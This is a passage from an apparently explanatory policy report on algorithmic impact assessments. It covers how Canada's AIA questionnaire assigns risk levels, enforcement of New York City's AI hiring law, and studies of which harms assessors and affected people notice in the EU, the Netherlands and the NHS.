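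That comparison is unfair to the departments, since many of these systems make no decisions about people and fall outside the Directive. For example, the OECD describes one entry as an assistant that answers civil servants' questions about travel rules and expense claims, which does not affect any client's rights. On the other hand, some published AIAs may cover rule-based software that does not belong in an AI register.

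In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto analysed all 409 entries. Government employees were the intended users of 86% of the systems. About 44% were still in development, and 39%, or roughly 160 systems, were in production. About 21% used personal information, and another 24% of the entries did not specify their data. If the 21% also holds for systems in production, about 34 of them use personal information. This is a rough guess, and the Directive's test is about decisions rather than data, but it suggests that the true gap could be much smaller than 22 against 409.

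A system "for employees" can still affect the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search ranks and flags travellers for its officers, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Another tool picks out "essential details" for officials who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers. Das and colleagues note that few entries show a completed AIA and see this as a sign of a gap between the Directive and practice. Because they studied the register rather than the systems, they could not say which departments had skipped a required AIA.

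They also looked for Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process applications for visas and for study and work permits. It does not appear in the register under that name, although lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. The department has maintained that Chinook contains no AI and no built-in decision-making algorithms. If so, there is a case for leaving it out of an AI register, but it may still need an AIA, because the Directive also covers tools that only support an official's decision.

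The register also cannot independently show which systems escape assessment. According to the OECD, the government assembled it from existing sources, including the AIAs themselves, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, so it could easily omit a system that nobody had assessed or asked about. It leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register would be more useful if it stated, for every system, whether the Directive applies and why.

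### New York City's hiring law

In New York City, private employers judge for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them. The law, which took effect in 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. It requires a bias audit, which is much narrower than an impact assessment. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool, but it doesn't have to fix a bad result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves much to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

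Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law therefore does not cover an employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, and outsiders cannot easily check how much weight the recruiters give it. Companies could make a similar argument under the EU's exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision, although the EU's rule on profiling should keep software that scores applicants in the high-risk category.

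For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Each of the other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that its tool did not count. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

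In December 2025, auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department has committed to adopting most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

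The city has the same problem with its own software. A separate state audit in 2026 criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office responded that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more honestly, or only that they are using more AI.

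## How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into a risk level

Once a Canadian department accepts that the Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers its system, it completes the AIA to find out which safeguards the system needs. Officials' answers earn points, the points add up to a percentage, and the percentage puts the system in one of four impact levels. Because nobody at the Treasury Board chooses the level, the scoring rules determine such things as whether a human has to make the final decision on someone's claim.

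### From answers to a level

The current rules are in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which the Secretariat last updated on 28 May 2026. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Risk area | What officials describe | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the clients, the legal authority | 10 | 22 |
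| System | What it does and who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it uses protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security classification | 16 | 55 |

The total is the raw impact score. Officials then answer 41 questions about mitigation measures, worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultations and 67 for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Mitigation points count only if they reach 80% of the maximum, so a department needs at least 62.

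- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the score equals the raw impact score × 0.85.
- The score divided by 169 gives the percentage. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

Suppose a department builds a tool that recommends which disability claims to refuse, and its risk answers add up to 95 points. That is 56% of 169, which puts the tool at Level III. The score stays at 95 if the department earns 61 mitigation points, but with 62 it falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48%, which puts the tool at Level II.

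The raw scores that lead to each level are as follows, if the tool rounds to the nearest whole per cent:

| Level | Raw score with up to 61 mitigation points | Raw score with 62 or more |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–43 | 0–50 |
| II | 44–85 | 51–100 |
| III | 86–127 | 101–150 |
| IV | 128–169 | 151–169 |

The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and it doesn't change the level of most systems. It matters only for raw scores of 44 to 50, 86 to 100 and 128 to 150, about a quarter of the scale.

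### What a lower level removes

The table below lists some of the duties in the version of the Directive in force in April 2024. The numbers of peer reviewers come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
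| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation on how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one when the department refuses a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

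When the disability tool drops from Level III to Level II, the department must still get a peer review and tell claimants that it uses the tool. But the Directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision, the deputy head to approve the system, or the department to publish the extra documentation. With the 62nd mitigation point, the Directive would allow the department to refuse claims automatically, although other law might still prevent it.

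A drop from Level II to Level I removes different protections, namely the peer review, the notice, the individual explanation and Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how the system might affect different groups of people.

The Secretariat has since amended the Directive. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2024), a consultation draft, proposed requiring notice at Level I too, and approval by the responsible assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. It also proposed that staff should be able to override the system at every level. The section numbers the Secretariat cited in May 2026 match neither the draft nor the 2023 text, so the adopted duties may differ from both. According to *SCITUS* (2026), existing systems had to comply by 24 June 2026.

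### A published assessment that scored 30

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the Machine Learning Workload project shows what the questionnaire produces. When new information arrives about someone's unemployment benefit, officers must recalculate the claim. The department receives about 300,000 such cases a year, and received more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff could then close the "no change" cases and concentrate on the rest.

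The project scored 30 raw points and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I. In the published answers, questions about data contributed 18 of the 30 raw points, mostly because the system uses personal information, draws on several sources and connects to other IT systems. Questions about effects on people's rights, equality, health, income and the environment contributed only five, because the department chose "little to no impact" for all of them, and those answers are worth one point each.

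The document gives the system's purpose, the type of model (a random forest, which combines many decision trees) and the name of the official who filled it in. It also shows which safeguards the department lacked. The department had consulted nobody outside the federal government and had not done a Gender-based Analysis Plus of the data, and it answered that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations.

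The most important number, the department's claim that the model is right about "no change" claims 90% of the time, is hard to interpret. It could mean that 90% of the claims the model marks as "no change" need no change. If staff closed 100,000 claims on that basis, about 10,000 closures would be wrong, and some of those people would be owed money. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, in which case the figure can't be used to work out how many closures are wrong. The department recognised that the worst case was a person missing out on a higher benefit, but it still rated the effect on people's economic interests as little or none.

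Two safeguards could catch such errors. Agents check a random sample of the "no change" claims, and an officer does the recalculation if a client asks about the file. But the department had no duty to notify clients at Level I, and people who don't know that software has set their claim aside have little reason to ask.

Some of the answers suggest that nobody checked them closely. The department pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog under six questions, including the ones asking why the effects on rights and equality would be small. It answered that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points, but also that the information stays in a closed system unconnected to any other, which earned a mitigation point. Correcting either answer would not have raised the score, so the contradiction probably didn't affect the risk level, but the department was still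 able to publish an AIA containing it.

The document also doesn't give the maximum score for that version of the questionnaire, so readers can't calculate the project's percentage or how close it was to Level II. On the 2026 scale, 30 points would be 18%, but the questionnaire has changed since that earlier version.

More detailed answers would help, but the format limits them. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the software Canada's immigration department uses to sort visa applications, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the department's AIA call for a long written answer. The published form therefore contains little about the people affected or how staff use the software.

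The biggest gap in the evidence on whether assessments change decisions is that departments don't have to publish their first AIA. The Secretariat tells them to complete the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before production, and to publish the second one as the final result. Comparing the two would show whether a department added a safeguard or dropped a data source between them, but outsiders usually see the answers only after the design is settled.

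### The jump at 80%

The 80% line has a reasonable purpose. If every mitigation point lowered the score a little, a department could bring a risky system down a level with a few easy measures. Under the current rule, it gets no reduction until it has most of the safeguards on the list, so a department just short of the line has a reason to add more.

But in the disability example, the 62nd point lowers the score by 14.25 points, while the 61 before it and the 15 after it don't lower it at all. A department with 61 points can avoid the human decision-maker by answering "yes" to one more question. Some of these points are easy to get. In the unemployment benefit AIA, the department earned one for consulting colleagues inside government, including its legal services, which the Directive requires anyway. A department could reach 62 without consulting anyone, since the other measures are worth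 67 points.

More seriously, many of the measures don't make a wrong decision less likely or less harmful. Several mitigation questions in the unemployment benefit AIA concern the audit trail, the record of what the system recommended and which version it used. A good audit trail helps an official reconstruct why the department refused a disability claim, but the claimant has still lost the money. It seems odd that good record-keeping helps remove the human who might have caught the mistake.

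Under the Secretariat's guidance, carrying out the measures the Directive requires does not change a project's impact level; only a new AIA can do that. But departments complete a new AIA before production, and any measures they have added by then count towards the 80%. According to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials in the design phase answer whether they *will* test their data for bias, while officials in the implementation phase answer whether they have a documented process for doing so. The second assessment should therefore record what is in place rather than what is planned, if officials answer it carefully.

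### When officials do not know the answer

The Secretariat instructs officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has, but incautious for risk questions, because not knowing about a danger counts the same as having ruled it out.

The Secretariat does not explain the instruction, but a plausible reason is that officials may not have chosen the data or the supplier when they first complete the AIA. If every unknown received the maximum score, nearly all new projects would start at a high risk level, and departments might stop taking the early result seriously. The second AIA lets them correct the score.

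But the instruction also applies to the second AIA, when "we don't know" is much more worrying. Suppose a system's true raw score is 48, or 28%, which is Level II. Its officials don't know whether it will draw on several data sources or connect to other IT systems, so they answer "no" to both questions. In the unemployment benefit AIA, each "yes" was worth four points. If those weights still apply, the score falls to 40, or 24%, which is Level I.

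People outside the department may not notice an error in its answers. Peer reviewers must first check the AIA answers and confirm the impact level, and they should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* includes a question about whether errors in the answers point to a different level. This review is a check on optimistic scoring, although the department picks the reviewers. But it starts at Level II, so a system wrongly placed at Level I doesn't get the review that would find the error.

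New Zealand's government takes the opposite approach in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm threshold assessment questionnaire*, a short form for deciding whether a project needs a full assessment. A single "Yes" or "Unsure" answer leads to the full assessment. This is easier to justify there because a false alarm only creates more paperwork, whereas a higher level in Canada brings lasting duties.

The 2025 wording of the Canadian questionnaire lets officials answer "Unsure" when they don't know whether their data represent their clients or contain biases that could lead to discrimination. They must explain why they are unsure, so readers of the published AIA can see the doubt. The document doesn't list the points for these answers, and the general instruction to choose the lowest score was still in place in May 2026.

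### What the government's own reviews changed

The Secretariat reviews the Directive regularly and has expanded the questionnaire. An early version had around 57 questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. There were 85 by the fall of 2024 and 106 in May 2026.

The third review led to amendments in April 2023. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a report for that review, Secretariat staff Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found that the Directive did not properly consider why a department wanted to automate a decision. It also did not require departments to publish anything about their peer reviews, and did not make clear when they had to release the AIA. The report recommended adding questions about the reasons for automation and publishing both documents before a system goes into production. It also recommended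 testing models for bias, since the old rule covered only the data, and extending the Directive to decisions about the government's own employees.

The unemployment benefit AIA used the version of the questionnaire with these new questions. One was about trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's aims, and the department answered that there were none. But officials who close claims to reduce a backlog face a trade-off, because they are likely to miss more underpayments if they work faster. The department could have discussed this in its answer, but the new question could not force it to.

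The fourth review, which began in 2024, paid more attention to compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each AIA and send the Secretariat a summary, before production, of how the system meets the Directive. By May 2026, the rules for updating an AIA included approval. The Secretariat also proposed to stop departments from replacing a peer review with an article in a peer-reviewed journal, because a journal's review was unlikely to cover the technical and ethical issues as broadly.

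Several of the new questions address weaknesses in the unemployment benefit AIA. Under the 2025 wording, officials must rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and explain the rating. They must also say whether they have assessed the system's performance for different client groups, whether they found differences and whether those differences are justified. To answer honestly, a department will have to look for errors that the older version let it describe in one sentence.

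The scoring has had less attention. After the third review, the Secretariat listed AIA scoring and the adequacy of measures for low-impact projects among the issues for future reviews (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*). The fourth review addressed low-impact projects by proposing notice at Level I. Its overview of proposals doesn't mention the 80% line.

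The Secretariat also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as inferring people's emotions to make a decision about them without human oversight. The AIA can't prohibit a use, because even a score of 100% only leads to more safeguards and a higher level of approval.

Benoit Deshaies, one of the three writers of the third review, believes that departments' AIAs have improved since the process began but still vary in quality, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Departments don't have to work with the Secretariat's team on an AIA, but Deshaies suggested that those that do produce more robust ones. He is well placed to judge, but he is not a neutral observer.

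### Should rights be added up?

A score has practical advantages. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level, and the level sets their duties without a meeting where a senior official could argue for fewer. The questionnaire is also quick to complete. The Government of Canada estimated that an earlier version would take at least 35 minutes (Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*). Anyone can inspect the weights, because developers stored the points for each answer in the tool's public source code (GitHub's *aia eia js*).

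This openness also makes the score easier to manipulate. Among the assessment forms compared in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, only Canada's scored answers in real time. An official who wants to avoid Level III can change an answer and see whether the level drops. The unemployment benefit AIA shows no sign of this, but an outsider would struggle to detect it.

A deeper objection is that adding up points lets a low score in one area hide a serious harm in another. The data questions carry more weight than the questions about impact. A system with the worst possible answers in the impact and decision areas, meaning its effects on people are severe and permanent, would get 60 points from them, or 36%, which is Level II. Under the April 2024 duties, it could make final decisions without a human unless it picked up at least 26 more points for its project, design,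 algorithm or data. Most systems that could ruin someone's life would probably pick up those points, because they tend to use personal information and serve vulnerable people. But their level would still depend partly on facts that have little to do with how badly a person could be hurt.

European FRIA methods avoid this by assessing each right separately. Mantelero's 2026 note for researchers in EU-funded programmes has assessors rate the impact on each right on a four-level scale, without adding or averaging the ratings. In the Catalan data protection authority's FRIA model, assessors judge the likelihood and severity of harm to each right and combine the two in a matrix. If a city's benefit software has a low impact on privacy and a very high one on non-discrimination, the assessment shows both, and good data security can't cancel out the effect on single mothers.

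These ratings depend more on judgement, so two careful teams could rate the same software differently, and an optimistic team could rate everything low. They also have no automatic consequences, unlike a Canadian impact level. Under Article 27, a deployer has the same duties whether it rates the impact on a right as low or very high.

Canada could keep its score but set a minimum level based on the worst rating for any right, so that a very high impact on people's rights or health would always require a human decision. The questionnaire already has a four-step scale for each of these, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The rule would still rely on departments to rate themselves honestly, and it would not have changed the result of the unemployment benefit AIA, which had "little to no impact" in every box.

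## What assessors find and what they miss

A points system or rating scale can only cover harms that somebody has thought of. Studies of organisations that assess their AI systems suggest that staff find real harms, especially biased results and misuse of personal data, but often overlook harms specific to the service they run. A good test would compare the harms an assessment predicted with those people suffered after launch, but the available studies record what staff said or wrote, so a missed harm shows up only if an outsider points it out.

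### Which rights come to mind

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 38 people about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The systems they discussed were in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twenty-six interviewees worked for providers or deployers, and the other 12 were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies.

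FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that none of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also checked for bias, and they were more aware of discrimination than the people FRA had interviewed for a similar study in 2020. The AI Act's duties did not apply yet, so the interviews show what organisations do before the Act requires them to assess rights.

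| Area | Providers and deployers interviewed | What they mostly raised | A right that none of them named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 6 | Discrimination, data protection, access to a remedy | Protection against removal |
| Education | 5 | Discrimination, privacy | Education |
| Employment | 4 | Discrimination | Freedom to choose an occupation |
| Law enforcement | 3 | Discrimination, which one person mentioned and then ruled out | Presumption of innocence |
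| Public benefits | 8 | Discrimination, privacy | Social security and social assistance |

People can find a harm without knowing the name of the right, so the last column is less alarming than it looks. Nobody in public benefits named the right to social security, but one provider mentioned that people could lose income. Several people in education said that software could misjudge how well a child reads. If an assessment records that a family may wrongly lose its benefit, it matters little to the family whether the form also cites Article 34 of the Charter.

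Knowing which right is at stake helps assessors identify some harms, because they can then work out what to ask next. An assessor considering the right of defence, for example, will ask whether a suspect can see the software's result and challenge it.

Other answers look more like missed harms. One provider sold software that recognises dialects, which officials use to check where asylum seekers come from. The provider saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said the result might influence the decision. An expert explained that if the software gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume the applicant is lying.

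The interviews on law enforcement follow a similar pattern. Police use one of the systems to judge whether a report of theft or burglary is false. An expert who had helped develop it thought the risks were very limited, because officers are biased without the software too. An independent expert pointed out that the software analyses reports written by officers, so their bias could affect its results. The software may also disadvantage people who speak the language less well, such as tourists and immigrants.

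Another system predicts how prisoners will behave. Its deployer said two audits had found no bias, while an expert said it seemed to give Roma prisoners higher risk scores. Both could be right, because the audits covered the variables the system uses, which may not include ethnicity.

These are single opinions from a small sample, and FRA does not claim that its interviews are representative. Experts who study a system's faults may also exaggerate them. But in all three cases the person closer to the system saw less risk.

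### What the form asks

People notice more when a form prompts them. In the study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, 38 students who had already taken a machine learning course filled in one of three real templates during an 80-minute class. The templates came from Microsoft, the Canadian government and a council of US federal chief information officers. Teams of three or four assessed an imagined video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to interview job applicants. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users.

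The students chose the most urgent value for their product, such as fairness or safety, before and after the exercise, and half of them changed their answer. Five students newly listed stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Several who had used the US form, the only one with a question about children, worried about children. Some students also raised concerns that nobody in the class had listed beforehand, such as job losses.

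The study had no comparison group that simply discussed the chatbot for 80 minutes, and the researchers ran no significance tests. It therefore can't show how much the forms helped overall. But the differences between the forms are hard to explain except by their questions.

The AI Office could probably get more deployers to consider the right to social security just by naming it in the FRIA template. FRA recommends guidance with practical examples for each high-risk area, which should also help. One company that assesses AI systems for clients uses a questionnaire covering about 50 rights. The company first asks what the system does so that it can skip irrelevant rights.

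A form can also limit what people consider. One student complained that the version of the Canadian form used at the time never made the team think about which groups the system could harm most. Students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot found that all three forms fitted it badly, since its harms would depend on what people used it for.

Many students also said they knew too little about the product. One team filled the gaps with assumptions about how the company had developed it and how people would use it. A prompt can remind someone to consider wrongful refusals, but it can't provide data on how often the software causes them.

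### Who was in the room

The Dutch FRAIA relies on a mixed team to notice more than a single official would. In 2023 the interior ministry arranged for outside moderators to guide government organisations through it. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 of these pilots, one of which was still unfinished. Eight were in municipalities, and four of those concerned social services, the closest match to our city's benefit software. The other participants included the tax administration, the military police and the education inspectorate.

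A standard pilot had three sessions totaling five hours. Moderators from Utrecht University or Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of government technology specialists, led the group through the questions while someone typed the answers on a shared screen.

Four of the five hours went to the algorithm's purpose, data, workings and use. Only one was for fundamental rights, a part that participants often found complicated. In some pilots the moderators prepared this part beforehand to make sure that the group identified the relevant rights. That was sensible, but the moderators may be responsible for some of what the teams found, and a city without a moderator might find less.

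Between three and 20 people took part in each session. Straatman and colleagues list about 50 job titles among the participants, including data engineers, lawyers, policy advisers and communications staff. Seven are for specialists in privacy or data protection, and none refers to discrimination or social work. The list also includes a "citizen" and a user of the algorithm, but it names each role only once, so it doesn't show how many pilots included a citizen. Some organisations asked what a citizens' panel would add.

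Small groups tended to include only the people who could answer the questions, so nobody asked critical questions. In large groups a few people did the talking, and those who did not know the case slowed everyone down. One participant said, "I have been told to attend these sessions, but I don't really understand why." Straatman and colleagues disagreed about the ideal size but recommend four to eight people.

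Participants generally liked the sessions, including those who had been sceptical. One said the FRAIA had exposed issues the organisation needed to act on, even outside the project. In some pilots, the team decided that the algorithm affected no fundamental right but found ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people responsible.

That is some evidence that the discussions brought up real problems. But Straatman and colleagues do not say what the problems were, because they made the feedback anonymous. In principle, the Utrecht moderators did not have access to the completed documents either. So readers can't judge whether the teams found the most important harms or only the ones that were easiest to spot.

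The pilots also provide little evidence about reluctant organisations or dangerous systems. Every organisation volunteered, and the organisers struggled to find enough volunteers even after opening the pilots to bodies other than municipalities. Straatman and colleagues point out that volunteers choose cases they feel reasonably comfortable with, so they are less likely to submit a very risky or controversial algorithm. Almost all the algorithms were already built or in use, so the teams were mostly checking colleagues' earlier choices.

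Five hours was usually enough to raise awareness and make a first list of risks, but not to investigate data quality or the algorithm's performance, which the teams could discuss only in general terms. Rijks ICT Gilde sometimes wanted to go deeper but often lacked the time, while Utrecht University thought the organisation should do this itself afterwards. In our city, such a team could agree that false alarms among single mothers would be serious and finish the assessment without anyone having counted them.

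### What the builders noticed

Staff who build a system can describe its harms in more detail. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analysed 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming company and eight interviews with employees. The assessments covered systems that recommend music and podcasts, personalise the service or manage subscriptions. Each team answered more than two dozen questions with help from a trained colleague.

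Many of the harms that the teams described were quite specific:

- One model made compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks, so newer artists lost exposure.
- Fraud detection could wrongly cut off genuine subscribers.
- Recommendations could be worse in countries where the company had little data.
- Search could work less well for niche genres and for people who didn't search in English.

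This is much more useful than writing "risk of bias" on a form, because an engineer can find the minimum number of tracks and change it. But Ashar and colleagues give categories and examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how many of the 107 assessments found something important. They also took part in the process they studied. They list as a limitation that the assessments did not directly involve people who might have experienced the harms.

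The stakes probably also affect how candid staff are. Writing that a playlist leaves out new artists is easier than writing that a government system wrongly flags parents for fraud, particularly if a regulator or a journalist may see the document. Public bodies may therefore get less candid answers from their staff than the streaming company did.

Even the company's own teams did not always understand the whole system. Some had inherited old software that few colleagues understood. Others depended on data from another team's systems, which made it hard to anticipate what listeners would experience. Many also didn't know how to measure fairness or what level of unfairness should worry them.

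### What the supplier knows

A city that buys its software usually knows less than those engineers. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider must tell deployers how accurate the system is and, when appropriate, how well it works for specific groups. The provider initially decides what is appropriate, and it may never have tested the system on single parents as a group.

An invented example shows why an average is not enough. Suppose the supplier of the benefit software correctly reports that the score wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, and the city has 10,000 honest applicants a year:

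- Of the 1,000 single mothers, the score wrongly flags 14%, or 140 people.
- Of the 9,000 other applicants, it wrongly flags 4%, or 360 people.
- The total is 500 people, or 5% of 10,000.

The score wrongly flags single mothers three and a half times as often as other applicants, but the city cannot tell this from the supplier's figure, and a careful team could discuss discrimination for five hours without finding it.

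Sometimes the supplier doesn't know either. One recruitment software provider in the FRA study had no data on candidates' ethnicity, because CVs often leave it out, and used nationality as a stand-in. People working on public benefits also said they lacked the sensitive data needed to test for discrimination, or did not know how to handle it. Data protection law limits the collection of such data for good reasons, but this may leave both the supplier and the city unable to measure discrimination.

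The supplier also has some freedom in how it presents the results, because there are many ways to measure bias. One deployer of recruitment software remarked that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". A city without its own data specialist will probably accept the supplier's interpretation.

Providers can't foresee every way staff will use the software, and deployers don't always know what happens afterwards. One asylum deployer used AI to find security-related information in interviews with applicants and passed it to the security authorities. "We have no feedback from the security authorities; that's our black box," the deployer told FRA. Without feedback, the deployer can't learn how often the software was wrong.

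Inviting the supplier to the discussion helps. In the Dutch pilots, external developers could answer technical questions about how the algorithm worked, and organisations said they understood it better afterwards. But several developers said the sessions took a lot of time, which they would have to charge to the client. One warned that many details may still be undecided in an early phase, when the assessment would be most useful.

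FRA suggests that deployers use the FRIA to check whether the provider has given them all the relevant information. The city would be wise to do this before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. Error rates by household type would be good to ask for.

### Asking the people affected

People affected by a system's decisions may notice risks that both its provider and its deployer miss. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, six of them about the software that assesses police reports. The only provider interviewed about law enforcement and one of the two deployers were not aware of any particular risks to fundamental rights. The six members of the public raised concerns about possible bias, privacy, incorrect use and, above all, the lack of transparency, and one asked how people could complain about a system they did not know existed.

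Six people are far too few to generalise from, and they unsurprisingly came up with some risks in a discussion about the software's risks. Still, they did so without any inside knowledge, which is notable. Parents in a separate group worried that software for assessing reading would struggle with local dialects and stuttering.

Consultation can also reveal practical problems that accuracy tests would not show. *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, describes an AI tool for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand. If the tool failed, patients were to be referred to a hospital, but clinicians told researchers that some patients would struggle to travel that far.

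But patients and applicants can't see every problem. The same report describes an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide who needed follow-up care. It rated White patients as more ill than Black patients who were just as ill, for years before anyone noticed. No single patient could have discovered this from experience, because it only shows up when someone compares large numbers of records. Similarly, the single mothers in our city could explain what a month without money does to a family, but they couldn't tell from their own cases that the software flags them three and a half times as often.

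Under Article 35(9) of the GDPR, a controller must seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". It must do so without harming commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. EU data protection regulators said in their 2017 guidelines that a controller should record its reasons if it decides not to seek these views or goes against them.

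The AI Act is weaker on this point. Consultation appears only in recital 96, which creates no duty, so a city that consults nobody doesn't have to explain why in its FRIA.

The recital, however, covers everyone the system is likely to affect, while the GDPR's wording refers only to people whose data the city processes. If a mother loses her benefit, for example, her child is affected whether or not the software holds any data about the child.

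The GDPR's qualification also gives controllers a lot of discretion. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, a single controller, legal expert or information governance team usually leads a DPIA, which limits wider involvement. Our city could hold one consultation and use the results in both its DPIA and its FRIA.

### A patient panel for medical data

The Ada Lovelace Institute also worked out in detail how such a consultation could run. Its partner was the AI Lab of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), which planned a National Medical Imaging Platform, a collection of patients' scans that researchers and companies could apply to use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) takes applicants through seven steps:

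1. The project team spends three to five hours discussing and writing down the best and worst outcomes, who could suffer harm, and how to prevent it.
2. The team submits this with its application, and a data access committee filters the applications.
3. The NHS AI Lab holds a workshop where patients and members of the public discuss that one project with the team.
4. The team revises its assessment in the light of the workshop.
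5. The committee reads the revised assessment and decides whether to give the team the data.
6. The NHS publishes the assessments of successful applicants.
7. The team revisits its assessment after two years, or earlier if the project changes significantly.

The best idea is in the third step, where the NHS runs the workshop instead of the team, and a rapporteur appointed by the NHS writes a separate report for the committee. If patients raise a serious objection and the team leaves it out of its revised assessment, the committee can still read about it. In an ordinary DPIA or FRIA, the organisation that wants the system holds the consultation and writes the summary.

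The team has to think about harms on its own before it meets the patients, so comparing the assessments from before and after the workshop would show what the workshop added. If both versions were kept and published, they would be unusually good evidence on whether consultation reveals harms that experts miss.

The NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* says the NHS was trying out the assessment for access to national collections of medical images, such as a database of chest scans from Covid-19 patients. The guide describes a plan, so it contains no results.

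A city would find this design harder to copy. The NHS controls data that companies want, so it can make the workshop a condition of access. A city that assesses its own software has no comparable body to organise the workshop, unless it asks another department, a university or an equality body.

### What consultation costs

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) acknowledges that careful consultation takes a lot of time and money. It leaves open who should take part, who should pay and how the results should influence the design.

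In the Dutch pilots, four to eight people spent five hours each on an assessment, or roughly 20 to 40 hours in total. Two or three moderators added 10 to 15 hours, not counting preparation. If the city added a four-hour workshop with 12 benefit applicants, two moderators and two members of the project team, that would take another 64 hours, more than all the earlier sessions together. The city would also have to find and pay the applicants, and perhaps arrange interpreters and childcare.

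The benefit could easily be larger. In the invented example, the software wrongly flags 500 applicants a year. If the workshop led to a change that prevented one in ten of these errors, 50 families a year would get their money on time, for a one-off effort of little more than an hour per family. But if the applicants only told the staff what they already knew, or if the city had already signed a contract that ruled out changes, the city would have spent the money for nothing.

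Outsiders also slow a discussion down. In the Dutch pilots, participants who knew little about the case frustrated those who knew it well. But the moderators, who were outsiders too, found it useful to be able to ask basic questions about things the team took for granted. Benefit applicants might ask such questions too, if the moderator gives them enough time and explains the jargon.

The Institute argues that some participation is better than none. That is probably true if the city listens, but a city that talks to two carefully chosen applicants can also write "we consulted the people affected" in its FRIA, and a reader could not tell the difference.

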